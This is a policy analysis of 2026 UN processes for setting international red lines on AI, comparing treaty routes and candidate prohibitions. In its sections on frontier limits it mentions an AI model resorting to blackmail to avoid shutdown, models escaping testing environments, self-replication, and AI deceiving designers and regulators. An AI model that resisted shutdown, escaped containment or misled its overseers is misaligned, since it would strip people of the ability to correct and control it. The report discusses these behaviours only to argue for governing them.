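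By September, Guterres was speaking more about catastrophe. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports that he devoted nearly half of his remarks at a press conference on 16 September to AI. He named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, and warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", the phrase Türk had used in his letter. He also said voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if only a few countries observed them.

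He repeated the list of existential threats in his last address to the General Assembly on 22 September, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) quotes him telling the countries that lead in AI to share information on emerging safety risks and cooperate on testing. He also asked leaders to create the conditions for "responsible pacing", which suggests slower development where safeguards lag, and to work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) adds that independent oversight would support the framework. In the same debate, Donald Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

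Guterres gave more detail on 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. allAfrica reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which he had not mentioned in his July speech.

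Reports differ on the timetable. allAfrica, which carried the UN's own news story, quotes Guterres asking states to "begin discussions". Xinhua and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) say he wanted a framework within a year. He may well have said both, but asking states to finish within a year is much more demanding than asking them to begin. Either way, his successor will have to take on the work.

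### One instrument or two

| | Guterres | Türk |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | All states and AI companies; in September, the leading AI countries in particular | Host states and supply-chain states for red lines; companies for safeguards |
| Kind of limit | Prohibited uses, plus safety standards for frontier AI | Prohibited behaviours, to judge by his examples |
| Legal form | A ban in international law for autonomous weapons; a pledge for child safety; otherwise unspecified | Unspecified for red lines; legal duties on companies to report incidents and carry out due diligence |
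| Verification | Common methods in July; independent evaluation of advanced models by November | Independent verification, with host states checking capabilities |
| Deadline | None for red lines; reportedly one year for the framework | None |

Türk and Guterres agree on autonomous weapons, and their views on verification had become similar by November. They differ most on who should set the limits. Türk appealed to the small group of states that could stop a frontier developer, while Guterres said in Shanghai that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI.

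Each approach suits the limits its author had in mind. Every country has courts, hospitals and police, so a rule that humans must make the important decisions in them does some good in each state that adopts it, even if the United States and China stay out. A rule against releasing models that escape their developers' control would achieve little without those two countries, however many others joined. The rules would also need different inspectors. A national court or human rights body can find out whether an official let software decide a case. Checking a frontier model takes technical experts with access to the developer's systems, and they would have to revise their tests as models improved.

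One argument for a single agreement is that developing countries want computing power and training, and could ask for them in return for supporting limits on frontier AI. A general treaty with separate protocols could also cover both subjects, but if states could choose which protocols to join, the result would in practice be two instruments. If states had to accept both parts together, a government opposed to one might reject the whole agreement, and the American position makes this likely.

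Two instruments therefore look more workable. One should combine Türk's red lines with the frontier standards that Guterres wants in his risk management framework, because the same tests could serve both. Negotiators would need to add a list of behaviours that bar a model from release. Guterres's own red lines would fit better in the second instrument, a human rights agreement open to every state.

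## What the UN's AI processes can and cannot decide

A government that wanted to propose a red line would have to take it to the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. The two bodies the UN created for AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, could not take up a draft because the Assembly gave neither the power to negotiate. The Panel assesses research, and the Dialogue is a two-day annual meeting.

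Both grew out of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres convened in October 2023. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It did not propose an agency with powers to inspect or enforce, though it suggested that states might need one if the risks grew. That month, member states agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on how the two bodies would work, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The talks took several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, and the Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025.

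### The limits in the 2025 resolution

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), confines both bodies to "the non-military domain". Negotiators made this explicit only late in the talks. A June draft of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) used "non-military" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, while the UN redraft of 17 July applied it to all the two bodies' activities.

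The exclusion rules out any discussion of the autonomous weapons that Guterres and Türk both want to ban. Its effect on frontier models is less clear, because hospitals and armies can use the same model. The resolution refers to AI "for military purposes", so a commercial model should be within the Dialogue's remit even if soldiers could also use it. But a government that did not want to discuss a subject such as a model's ability to attack computer networks could argue that it was military, and the resolution names nobody to settle the dispute.

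The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could report that developers have no reliable way to keep a model inside its testing environment, but it could not tell governments to ban the release of models that escape. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, works under a similar rule but has still had a large influence on treaties. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and that December the General Assembly opened the negotiations that produced the UN's climate convention in 1992.

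The Panel's task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" may restrict it more in practice. The resolution gives it no right to test models or see a company's unpublished results. If a developer does not disclose an escape, the Panel will probably not learn of it. The incident reports that Türk asked host states to require would help if governments published them or shared them with the Panel.

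The Dialogue is a "platform to discuss international cooperation" and share good practice. Any government can raise red lines there, because its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, and human oversight that complies with international law. But the Dialogue has no way to turn a discussion into a decision. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting on their own authority, and states do not vote on it or sign it.

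The Assembly gave the two bodies little money. In the resolution, it told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which they must disclose.

### The Scientific Panel and its first report

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General chose the nominees, weighing expertise, geography and gender, and the General Assembly appointed them.

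No more than two members of the Panel may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them. This makes it hard for either country to dominate the Panel, but it also limits how many members have first-hand experience of frontier AI development. The resolution bars UN employees from membership but allows people who work for AI companies, who must disclose their financial and professional interests.

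The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the UN record of the meeting, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had asked for the vote and, according to Digital Watch, strongly objected to the Panel's creation. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote on such an important matter.

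The United States objected only after the same administration had let the founding resolution pass by consensus six months earlier. No European ally voted with it. The result shows that American opposition alone cannot stop the Assembly from acting on AI. The 117 states in favour were only approving a list of experts, so their votes are not evidence that they want binding rules on AI, and another 72 members did not vote.

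On 6 July, less than five months after its members took office, the Panel presented what the UN calls a preliminary report. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, describes the report's main safety finding as a growing gap between what AI can do and the methods available to manage the risks. The Panel also expressed concern that regions were regulating AI in increasingly different ways. Guterres drew on the report to warn about weaker human oversight and persuasive falsehoods. These warnings bear on loss of control and misuse, although weaker oversight is a condition for losing control of a system rather than an example of it.

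A gap between capabilities and risk management supports the general case for red lines, but drafters cannot use it to decide where to put them. If tests for dangerous behaviour are unreliable, a model might pass them and still escape after release. The most useful next step the Panel could take for drafters would be to assess which dangerous behaviours researchers can already measure well enough to support a rule. This would be within its mandate because it concerns the state of the evidence, not what governments should do.

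The report also came too early to assess the July hack of Hugging Face that Türk's office later cited. The Panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue in May 2027. Before then, the Panel's co-chairs can update the Assembly, as the resolution allows up to twice a year.

### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that they included more than 60 ministers, among over 3,000 participants. But *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. At an event reported on by the Global Network Initiative, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, gave figures of over 100 countries and 2,200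 participants. Some of these figures may include people who followed online or were in Geneva for other conferences that week. By the UN's count, far more countries attended than had voted for the Panel.

The organisers divided the discussions into four themes: opportunities, gaps in access and skills, safety, and human rights. The recording of the safety session, the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, lasts just under three hours, which would have allowed about a minute per delegation if every delegation had spoken.

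The resolution requires only the summary from the meeting, but Tammsaar had hoped for more than this mandate allowed. Beforehand he told the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that the meeting should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed that the Dialogue work towards a Global AI Governance Roadmap, with priorities and a sequence of steps.

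In that summary, Tammsaar and his co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do much for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
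- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the AI life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

The co-chairs' four areas of convergence do not include red lines, although Guterres had made them one of his priorities at the opening. The closest is the one on human rights, but a developer could "consider" children's rights and still release the product. The four areas are also the co-chairs' own interpretation of the discussion, so a government that disagrees with one has not broken any commitment.

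Campaigners discussed red lines more directly at one of the consultations around the Dialogue, which Türk's office helped to organise. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, participants said that states should prohibit, or at least suspend, AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights and dignity. They also wanted affected communities to help decide where to draw the lines.

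### What the 2027 session could agree

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the Dialogue's co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea.

Their job is larger than their predecessors'. The resolution instructs them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 2027–28 session, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

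This is the best opportunity to pursue red lines within the UN's existing AI process. A government could ask Williams and Cha to make limits on dangerous AI behaviour one of the priority areas, and then use the review to propose negotiations. At this stage, it would only need to agree that limits are needed, and their wording could be settled later.

The word "agree" poses a difficulty because the resolution sets no voting rule for the consultations, and UN diplomats usually run such talks by consensus. A single determined government could therefore keep red lines out of the result, and given Trump's remarks in September, the United States might well do so. The co-chairs could still record that many states wanted red lines. That would be weaker than an agreement, but supporters could cite it in the Assembly.

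The route is also slow. The review cannot begin before September 2027, a year after Türk's speech, and any treaty talks it led to would start later. A government that wanted to move faster would have to go directly to one of the UN's older bodies.

### The Human Rights Council's autumn session

Türk made his appeal on the first day of the Human Rights Council's 63rd session, which was over by 7 October. *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss government said the session had focused on AI. The two resolutions that Switzerland led were about transitional justice (how societies deal with past atrocities), though it saw a role for AI in that work.

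The main AI text was a new resolution on the implications of AI for human rights. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a collection of civil society groups' reactions, credits it with recognising that AI can affect economic, social and cultural rights and damage the environment. The resolution also acknowledges that countries have taken up AI unevenly and that the wealth it creates is highly concentrated. The groups regretted that it paid too little attention to surveillance and to freedom of assembly and association, and wanted stronger language on the harm AI does to marginalised people. They mention a "core group" of states behind the resolution but do not name its members or report a vote.

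Judging by what the groups praised and criticised, the resolution describes harms more than it prohibits anything. The omission of surveillance is significant because surveillance is among the most familiar candidates for a ban. If the Council could not agree on strong language about surveillance, it would probably find a ban even harder to agree on.

China sponsored another text that touched on AI. Xinhua's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026) reports that on 5 October the Council adopted by consensus a resolution on accessibility that China had proposed on behalf of 47 countries. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, said it called on countries to prioritise innovation, inclusiveness, openness, fairness, safety and security when they develop digital technology. Cuba and Egypt spoke in support, and some supporters welcomed its provisions on technical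 help for developing countries.

At the start of the session, Arete News reported competing proposals for governing AI but did not identify them. If China's text was one of them, it posed little competition. It is mainly about disabled and older people, and its call for both innovation and safety does not prevent another group of states from passing its own text on AI and human rights.

The Council also adopted its July 2025 resolution on new technologies without a vote. UN Human Rights Council records list 40 sponsors for one draft under the same title. Most were European, but they also included countries such as South Korea, Brazil, Singapore and Morocco. Neither the United States nor China was a sponsor. Broad principles pass easily because they don't require anyone to stop a particular practice. A resolution that named a forbidden practice would be much more likely to go to a vote.

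Besides passing resolutions, the Council could set up a working group of governments to draft a treaty on AI, which would suit Guterres's red lines on decisions about people. It set up such a group for business and human rights in 2014, by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions, but after more than ten years of sessions states had still not agreed on a treaty.

The Council is also short of money. Awa Dabo, Türk's deputy, told the Council in August that its intergovernmental working groups were holding fewer and shorter meetings. According to the UN transcript, her office's regular budget had fallen from $246 million in 2025 to $221 million in 2026, and the office had so far received only about 80% of it.

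The United States' absence is a bigger problem for red lines on frontier AI. The groups that ISHR quotes accuse it of "persistent non-cooperation" with the Council's periodic reviews. A government that will not take part in reviews of its own record is unlikely to let the Council supervise its AI companies.

### The General Assembly this autumn

The Assembly's rules for the Panel and the Dialogue did not require it to decide anything about them in autumn 2026. Apart from the appointment of the co-chairs, the next steps were the 2027 consultations and the review that follows.

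The UN handles military AI separately. South Korea and the Netherlands won adoption of a resolution on it for the third year in a row, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The Panel and the Dialogue cannot take up military subjects, but the Assembly that created them can, so a government could propose that the Assembly deal with civilian and military red lines together. That proposal might lose the support of states that accept limits on commercial AI but not on their armed forces.

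The Assembly has also agreed on civilian AI before. In March 2024 it adopted a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 other countries backed it, according to Mishra (2024), *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. So the subject itself was once uncontroversial in the Assembly, and the disagreement since then has been about how large a role the UN should have.

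### Who could open treaty talks

The table compares what each body could do with a proposed red line. It includes the Security Council because only the Council could impose a red line on states that had not accepted it.

| Body | May discuss it | May recommend it | May negotiate a treaty | May verify compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Only the evidence for it | No | No | No; it reviews existing research |
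| Global Dialogue | Yes, for civilian AI | Not as a body, though the 2027 consultations could make it a priority area | No | No |
| Human Rights Council | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a working group | It can investigate abuses, but needs consent to enter a country |
| General Assembly | Yes, including military AI | Yes | Yes, through a committee or conference | It has no inspectors; a treaty could create some |
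| Security Council | Yes, if it sees a threat to peace | Yes, and it can make some decisions binding | No | It can order inspections, unless a permanent member vetoes them |

A government would open talks in the Assembly by tabling a draft resolution to set up a negotiating committee or call a conference. The draft would have to define the subject, set a timetable and rules for making decisions, and provide for funding. It might not have to go through one of the Assembly's specialised committees first. The 2025 resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue went straight to the full Assembly under a general agenda item on strengthening the UN system.

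No state has a veto in the General Assembly. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the states voting, not counting abstentions. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for certain important questions, including recommendations on international peace and security. Opponents of an AI treaty might argue that a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe is one of these questions, especially if its sponsors had repeatedly called AI an existential threat.

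The closest precedent is the UN cybercrime treaty. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to open talks on the treaty, which Russia had proposed. The United States and the EU's members voted against but joined the negotiations anyway, and the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. A red-lines proposal could thus begin with well under half of the UN's members in favour and still end in an agreed text. But the cybercrime treaty took five years, which would be a long time in AI, and its opponents had a strong reason to join the talks because they feared what it might say about surveillance and free expression.

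The United States would have a similar choice with an AI treaty, to influence the text or stay away from the talks. It could not stop the talks alone, but it could refuse to pay or lobby other states to vote against them. It could also move to postpone the decision, as it did unsuccessfully over Türk's reappointment. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, so a large minority could try to deny the committee its funding.

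The decision rule would matter most once talks began. If the committee worked by consensus, the United States, China or any other participant could block a red line it disliked. If the committee could vote, a majority could finish a treaty despite such objections, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

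## Choosing what to prohibit

Diplomats drafting a treaty would need a list of prohibitions to negotiate over, and neither Türk nor Guterres gave them one for frontier AI. Campaigners, scientists, human rights experts and the EU have all drawn up lists, but they disagree about which dangers matter most.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The best-known proposals come from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the campaign at a high-level UN meeting in September 2025, according to its organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society (2025). By mid-2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former High Commissioner Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub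 Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, but no leading American developer did. The signatories include former heads of state but no serving head of government.

The organisers offer ten examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one, and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Six concern what people do with AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch. The other four concern the systems themselves, such as AI that can copy itself without permission.

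The campaign asked governments for an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but its own plan for that deadline went only as far as starting negotiations. Either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting them, or a group of willing states would announce treaty talks. The organisers had also hoped that the Global Dialogue would define clear and verifiable red lines in July, but it did not.

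The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. The Next Web noted in September that none existed, and the texts governments have signed since are mostly about testing. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify the thresholds.

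Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November. In their *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), they promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Red lines would cover much the same subjects, but evaluations only measure risk, so governments would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

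Later that month, at the Bridgetown summit, participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, Xinhua reported. The summit's own Call to Action was about investment in developing countries. Guterres also asked states there for a risk framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if states met that deadline, they could take until almost the end of 2027.

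The campaign's organisers, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, have also changed their emphasis. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published in September, recalls the deadline but sets no new one. It gives priority to a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes itself more capable. The organisers want governments to restrict it until developers can do it safely, and to start negotiating thresholds now. They also write that Türk had already asked companies to limit it, which, if true, is the closest he has come to naming a red line of his own.

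### What the EU already prohibits

The EU's list of prohibitions is probably the most useful model for a treaty, because 27 countries already apply it. Other jurisdictions also have red lines in binding law, although The Next Web calls Europe the only one that does. The OECD post on red lines mentions prohibitions in US state laws and Chinese rules that keep generative AI away from forbidden topics.

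Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits:

- social scoring
- subliminal manipulation, and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases
- sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from their biometric data
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them
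- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people

Violating the EU AI Act's bans carries the Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover. The Next Web points out that these bans all restrict how people use AI, not what a system may be capable of.

Two newer EU bans come closer to doing so. They cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material and AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent. The EU added them in a regulation published on 24 July 2026, described in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and they have applied since 2 December. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the bans apply both to systems built for these purposes and to any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such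 images if its provider has not taken adequate safety measures.

A general image generator could therefore break EU law because of what it can produce. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) calls the EU's ban conditional, since good safeguards can make the same generator lawful. Drafters could use a conditional ban for other dangerous capabilities that developers cannot easily remove from a model, such as knowledge of how to make weapons.

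### Proposals from human rights bodies

Human rights experts usually begin with the uses of AI that they think could never comply with human rights law. Bachelet called for a ban on such systems and a moratorium on remote biometric recognition. The International Commission of Jurists welcomed both proposals.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has been more specific. Its chairperson, Lyra Jakulevičienė, told states to set clear red lines on real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. The group also complained that existing laws contain broad exceptions. The EU's rules on facial recognition and predictive policing both have them, so red lines without exceptions would go further than the EU's.

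On 8 July 2026, Türk's office and two civil society coalitions held a session on red lines in Geneva. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants wanted to derive the lines from international human rights law, including economic and social rights. They wanted prohibitions stronger than the EU's and without its loopholes. They also argued that governments should act on harms that researchers and campaigners had already documented, without waiting for scientific consensus.

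They added that scale matters, because the cumulative effects of a practice, such as mass surveillance or building huge data centres, can make it unacceptable. This is a reasonable argument for regulation but a difficult basis for a red line, since someone would have to decide how many data centres to allow.

### Limits on frontier systems

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed an influential early statement of limits on AI systems themselves at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. It set five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their designers and regulators about whether they might do any of these things.

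The Global Call's examples include self-replication, weapons and cyberattacks, but not power-seeking or deception. The OECD post suggests that power-seeking may have been omitted because it is hard to define. An AI system that seeks more computing power to finish a harmless task is in a sense increasing its own power, but few people would want to ban that. The Global Call instead has a rule against building AI that people cannot immediately shut down once they have lost control of it. Its organisers took this rule from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 text backed by experts and civil society groups.

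A coalition of more than 60 rights groups and experts went much further on 29 September 2026 (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Its full statement, in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), calls on governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI at once and begin negotiating a binding agreement. Companies would stop work on these models and investors would pause funding.

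The halt would last until five conditions were met. Independent assessors would have to certify models before release, and companies would have to disclose serious incidents, failed tests and their spending on safety. Companies would also have to carry out human rights and environmental due diligence, with criminal liability for executives. Governments would strictly control AI in critical sectors such as health and finance. They would prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outpace efforts to contain it.

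Only this last condition is a red line. The moratorium is temporary, and it is broader because it would stop models that had not crossed a red line. The coalition defines frontier AI by its potential for severe or widespread harm, so governments would have to agree on which models qualify before halting any.

These proposals deal poorly with the behaviour that worried Türk. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would forbid developers to design AI that resists shutdown. This only partly covers his blackmail example, because developers do not usually design that behaviour into a model. None of the lists explicitly prohibits escape from a testing environment, although the moratorium coalition would require effective containment before certification. A committee should probably add this prohibition, given the breakouts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed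 in 2026.

### Where the lists overlap

The table sorts the main candidates by kind. A dash means the candidate is not on the list, or not among the examples its backers give.

| Candidate | Kind | Global Call | EU AI Act | UN Working Group | Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Use | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Yes | In part | Yes | – |
| Predictive policing | Use | – | In part | Yes | – |
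| Emotion recognition at work and school | Use | – | Yes | – | – |
| AI control of nuclear launches | Use | Yes | – | – | – |
| Autonomous weapons | Use | Yes | – | – | – |
| Mass manipulation | Use, by systems above a capability threshold in the Global Call | Yes | In part | – | – |
| Child sexual abuse material | Use; in the EU also a capability without safeguards | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Impersonation of humans | Use or behaviour | Yes | Only a duty to disclose | – | – |
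| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour or capability | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Serious cyberattacks | Capability | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Behaviour or capability | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| AI that people cannot shut down | Capability | Yes | – | – | – |
| Power-seeking | Behaviour | – | – | – | Yes |
| Deceiving designers and regulators | Behaviour or capability | – | – | – | Yes |

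The EU's prohibitions and the Beijing statement do not overlap. The EU mainly banned things that governments and companies do to people, while the scientists worried about what AI might do or help someone do. The Global Call overlaps heavily with both, but it only gives examples, so its signatories have not had to choose between the two approaches.

The Global Call describes its last group of examples as behaviours, but several would ban systems "capable of" something. Those are limits on capability, which are much stricter than limits on behaviour.

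The organisers see signs of agreement on what to prohibit. They say the same six subjects came up independently at all their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Representatives of the EU and countries including Brazil, India and Japan took part. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of agreement, because the campaign convened the workshops. The six subjects don't include social scoring or mass surveillance, although governments have already rejected both in UNESCO's Recommendation.

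### Testing four candidates

Five criteria are useful for choosing between the candidates. Severity is how much harm one breach could do, and irreversibility is whether that harm would be permanent. Breadth of agreement is how many states would accept the limit. A limit is clear if a developer and a regulator would usually agree on whether a system had crossed it. Breaches must also be detectable, because otherwise a state could break the rule without consequences.

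The criteria can conflict. The Global Call describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, but states agree most easily to prohibit things they never wanted to do. In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, probably because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Such a limit is worth having, but a committee that considered only whether states would agree would leave out the limits that would change behavior most.

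| | Severity | Irreversibility | Agreement | Clarity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | High for those affected | Low | Broad in principle | Moderate | Fairly easy for public schemes |
| Impersonation of humans | Usually low per case, but high in total | Low | Moderate | High for chatbots | Easy in tests, hard in fraud |
| Self-replication | Possibly catastrophic | High | Strong among scientists, untested among states | High for copying | Possible in tests, hard after release |
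| Help with biological weapons | Catastrophic | High | Very broad on the weapons themselves | Moderate | Possible in tests, but never complete |

**Social scoring.** All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the 2021 Recommendation, which rejects social scoring. The United States had already left UNESCO. China adopted the Recommendation, although critics often cite its social credit schemes as social scoring. States may therefore agree on the term more than on what it covers. Lenders and insurers also rate people by their behaviour. The EU deals with this by banning scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or that count against people in an unrelated part of life. A large public scheme is hard to hide because it needs rules and staff, and people notice when officials refuse them something. Although people cannot get back the years they spent under a scheme, a government can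 end it.

**Impersonation** is a weak candidate for a red line. The OECD post lists it both as a use, where someone tells AI to imitate a particular person, for example to defraud a relative, and as a behaviour, where a chatbot claims to be human. A regulator could easily test for the behaviour by asking a model thousands of times whether it is a person. Fraud is harder to detect because the victims don't know they are talking to a machine, and criminals will ignore the rule anyway. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required companies to tell users when they are interacting with AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). This duty does most of what a ban on deceptive chatbots would do, while still letting users ask AI to play a human character.

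**Self-replication.** If a model copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control, nobody could be sure of having deleted every copy. According to the OECD post, self-replication is easier to define than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That is true of copying but less so of self-improvement, which the Global Call includes in the same example. A developer that uses one model to help train the next is already partway to self-improvement, and it would be hard to say when it had gone too far.

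The Global Call would also allow self-replication and self-improvement that a human has explicitly authorised. Its organisers' newer proposal is stricter because it would restrict companies that want to pursue recursive self-improvement.

The Global Call cites a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which experts forecast that AI could become able to spread copies of itself online as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. If they are roughly right, a ban on this capability would soon cover ordinary frontier models. A ban on unauthorised copying, together with a duty to test for the capability, would remain workable for longer.

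Prohibiting AI from helping with biological weapons would extend a rule that states have already accepted. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the weapons themselves since 1975, and the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. The risk is also near enough to justify a limit on AI. According to the Global Call, in 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of biological misuse as medium for its newest models, and OpenAI rated it as high for its own.

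The main difficulty is clarity, because much of the knowledge that would help an attacker also helps vaccine developers. The OECD post's version forbids "detailed, actionable assistance" to unauthorised users, but experts would still need to work out the details. In a March 2026 report, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways people might misuse AI for chemical weapons, and a similar list for biology would help. Testers can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but they cannot try every way of getting past its refusals, and one failure could be enough for an attacker.

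By these criteria, an agreement on frontier AI should give first priority to prohibiting help with biological weapons, and second to prohibiting unauthorised self-replication. Governments are much more likely to support the weapons prohibition. A ban on social scoring belongs in a separate human rights agreement, along with Guterres's red lines. The American objection may apply to all of these limits, however. According to Global Times, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", so he was objecting to international control in general rather than to any particular prohibition.

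### Present harms and permitted harms

Many rights groups have worried that limits aimed at preventing human extinction would draw attention away from people AI is harming now. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* records their position at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They wanted governments to prioritize well-established harms, such as software that influences workers' pay or decides who receives social benefits.

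Some groups now want to address both present and future harms. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, distrusts the motives of AI executives but accepts that their technology is dangerous. She wants regulation that holds companies accountable for the harm they have already done and prevents future harm. The moratorium coalition, whose work includes labour, racial justice and civil liberties, cites existential risk as well as mass fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs. Some of its demands would help with both kinds of harm. For example, an inspector with access to a company's systems could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

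This reply is persuasive about what governments should want, but less persuasive about what they will have time to do. Diplomats and human rights staff are scarce, and negotiations on frontier AI could easily take up most of their attention. The subjects missing from the Global Call's workshops suggest that this concern about capacity is justified. A separate human rights agreement would help only if states gave it its own negotiators and money.

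Another objection is that a short list of prohibitions implies permission for everything else. A company could defend a harmful product by saying it crossed no red line. The OECD post acknowledges that red lines are not a complete solution. A treaty could state that its list leaves all other legal duties in place, including human rights due diligence. The EU's AI Act already supplements its prohibitions with a second tier of rules for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and policing.

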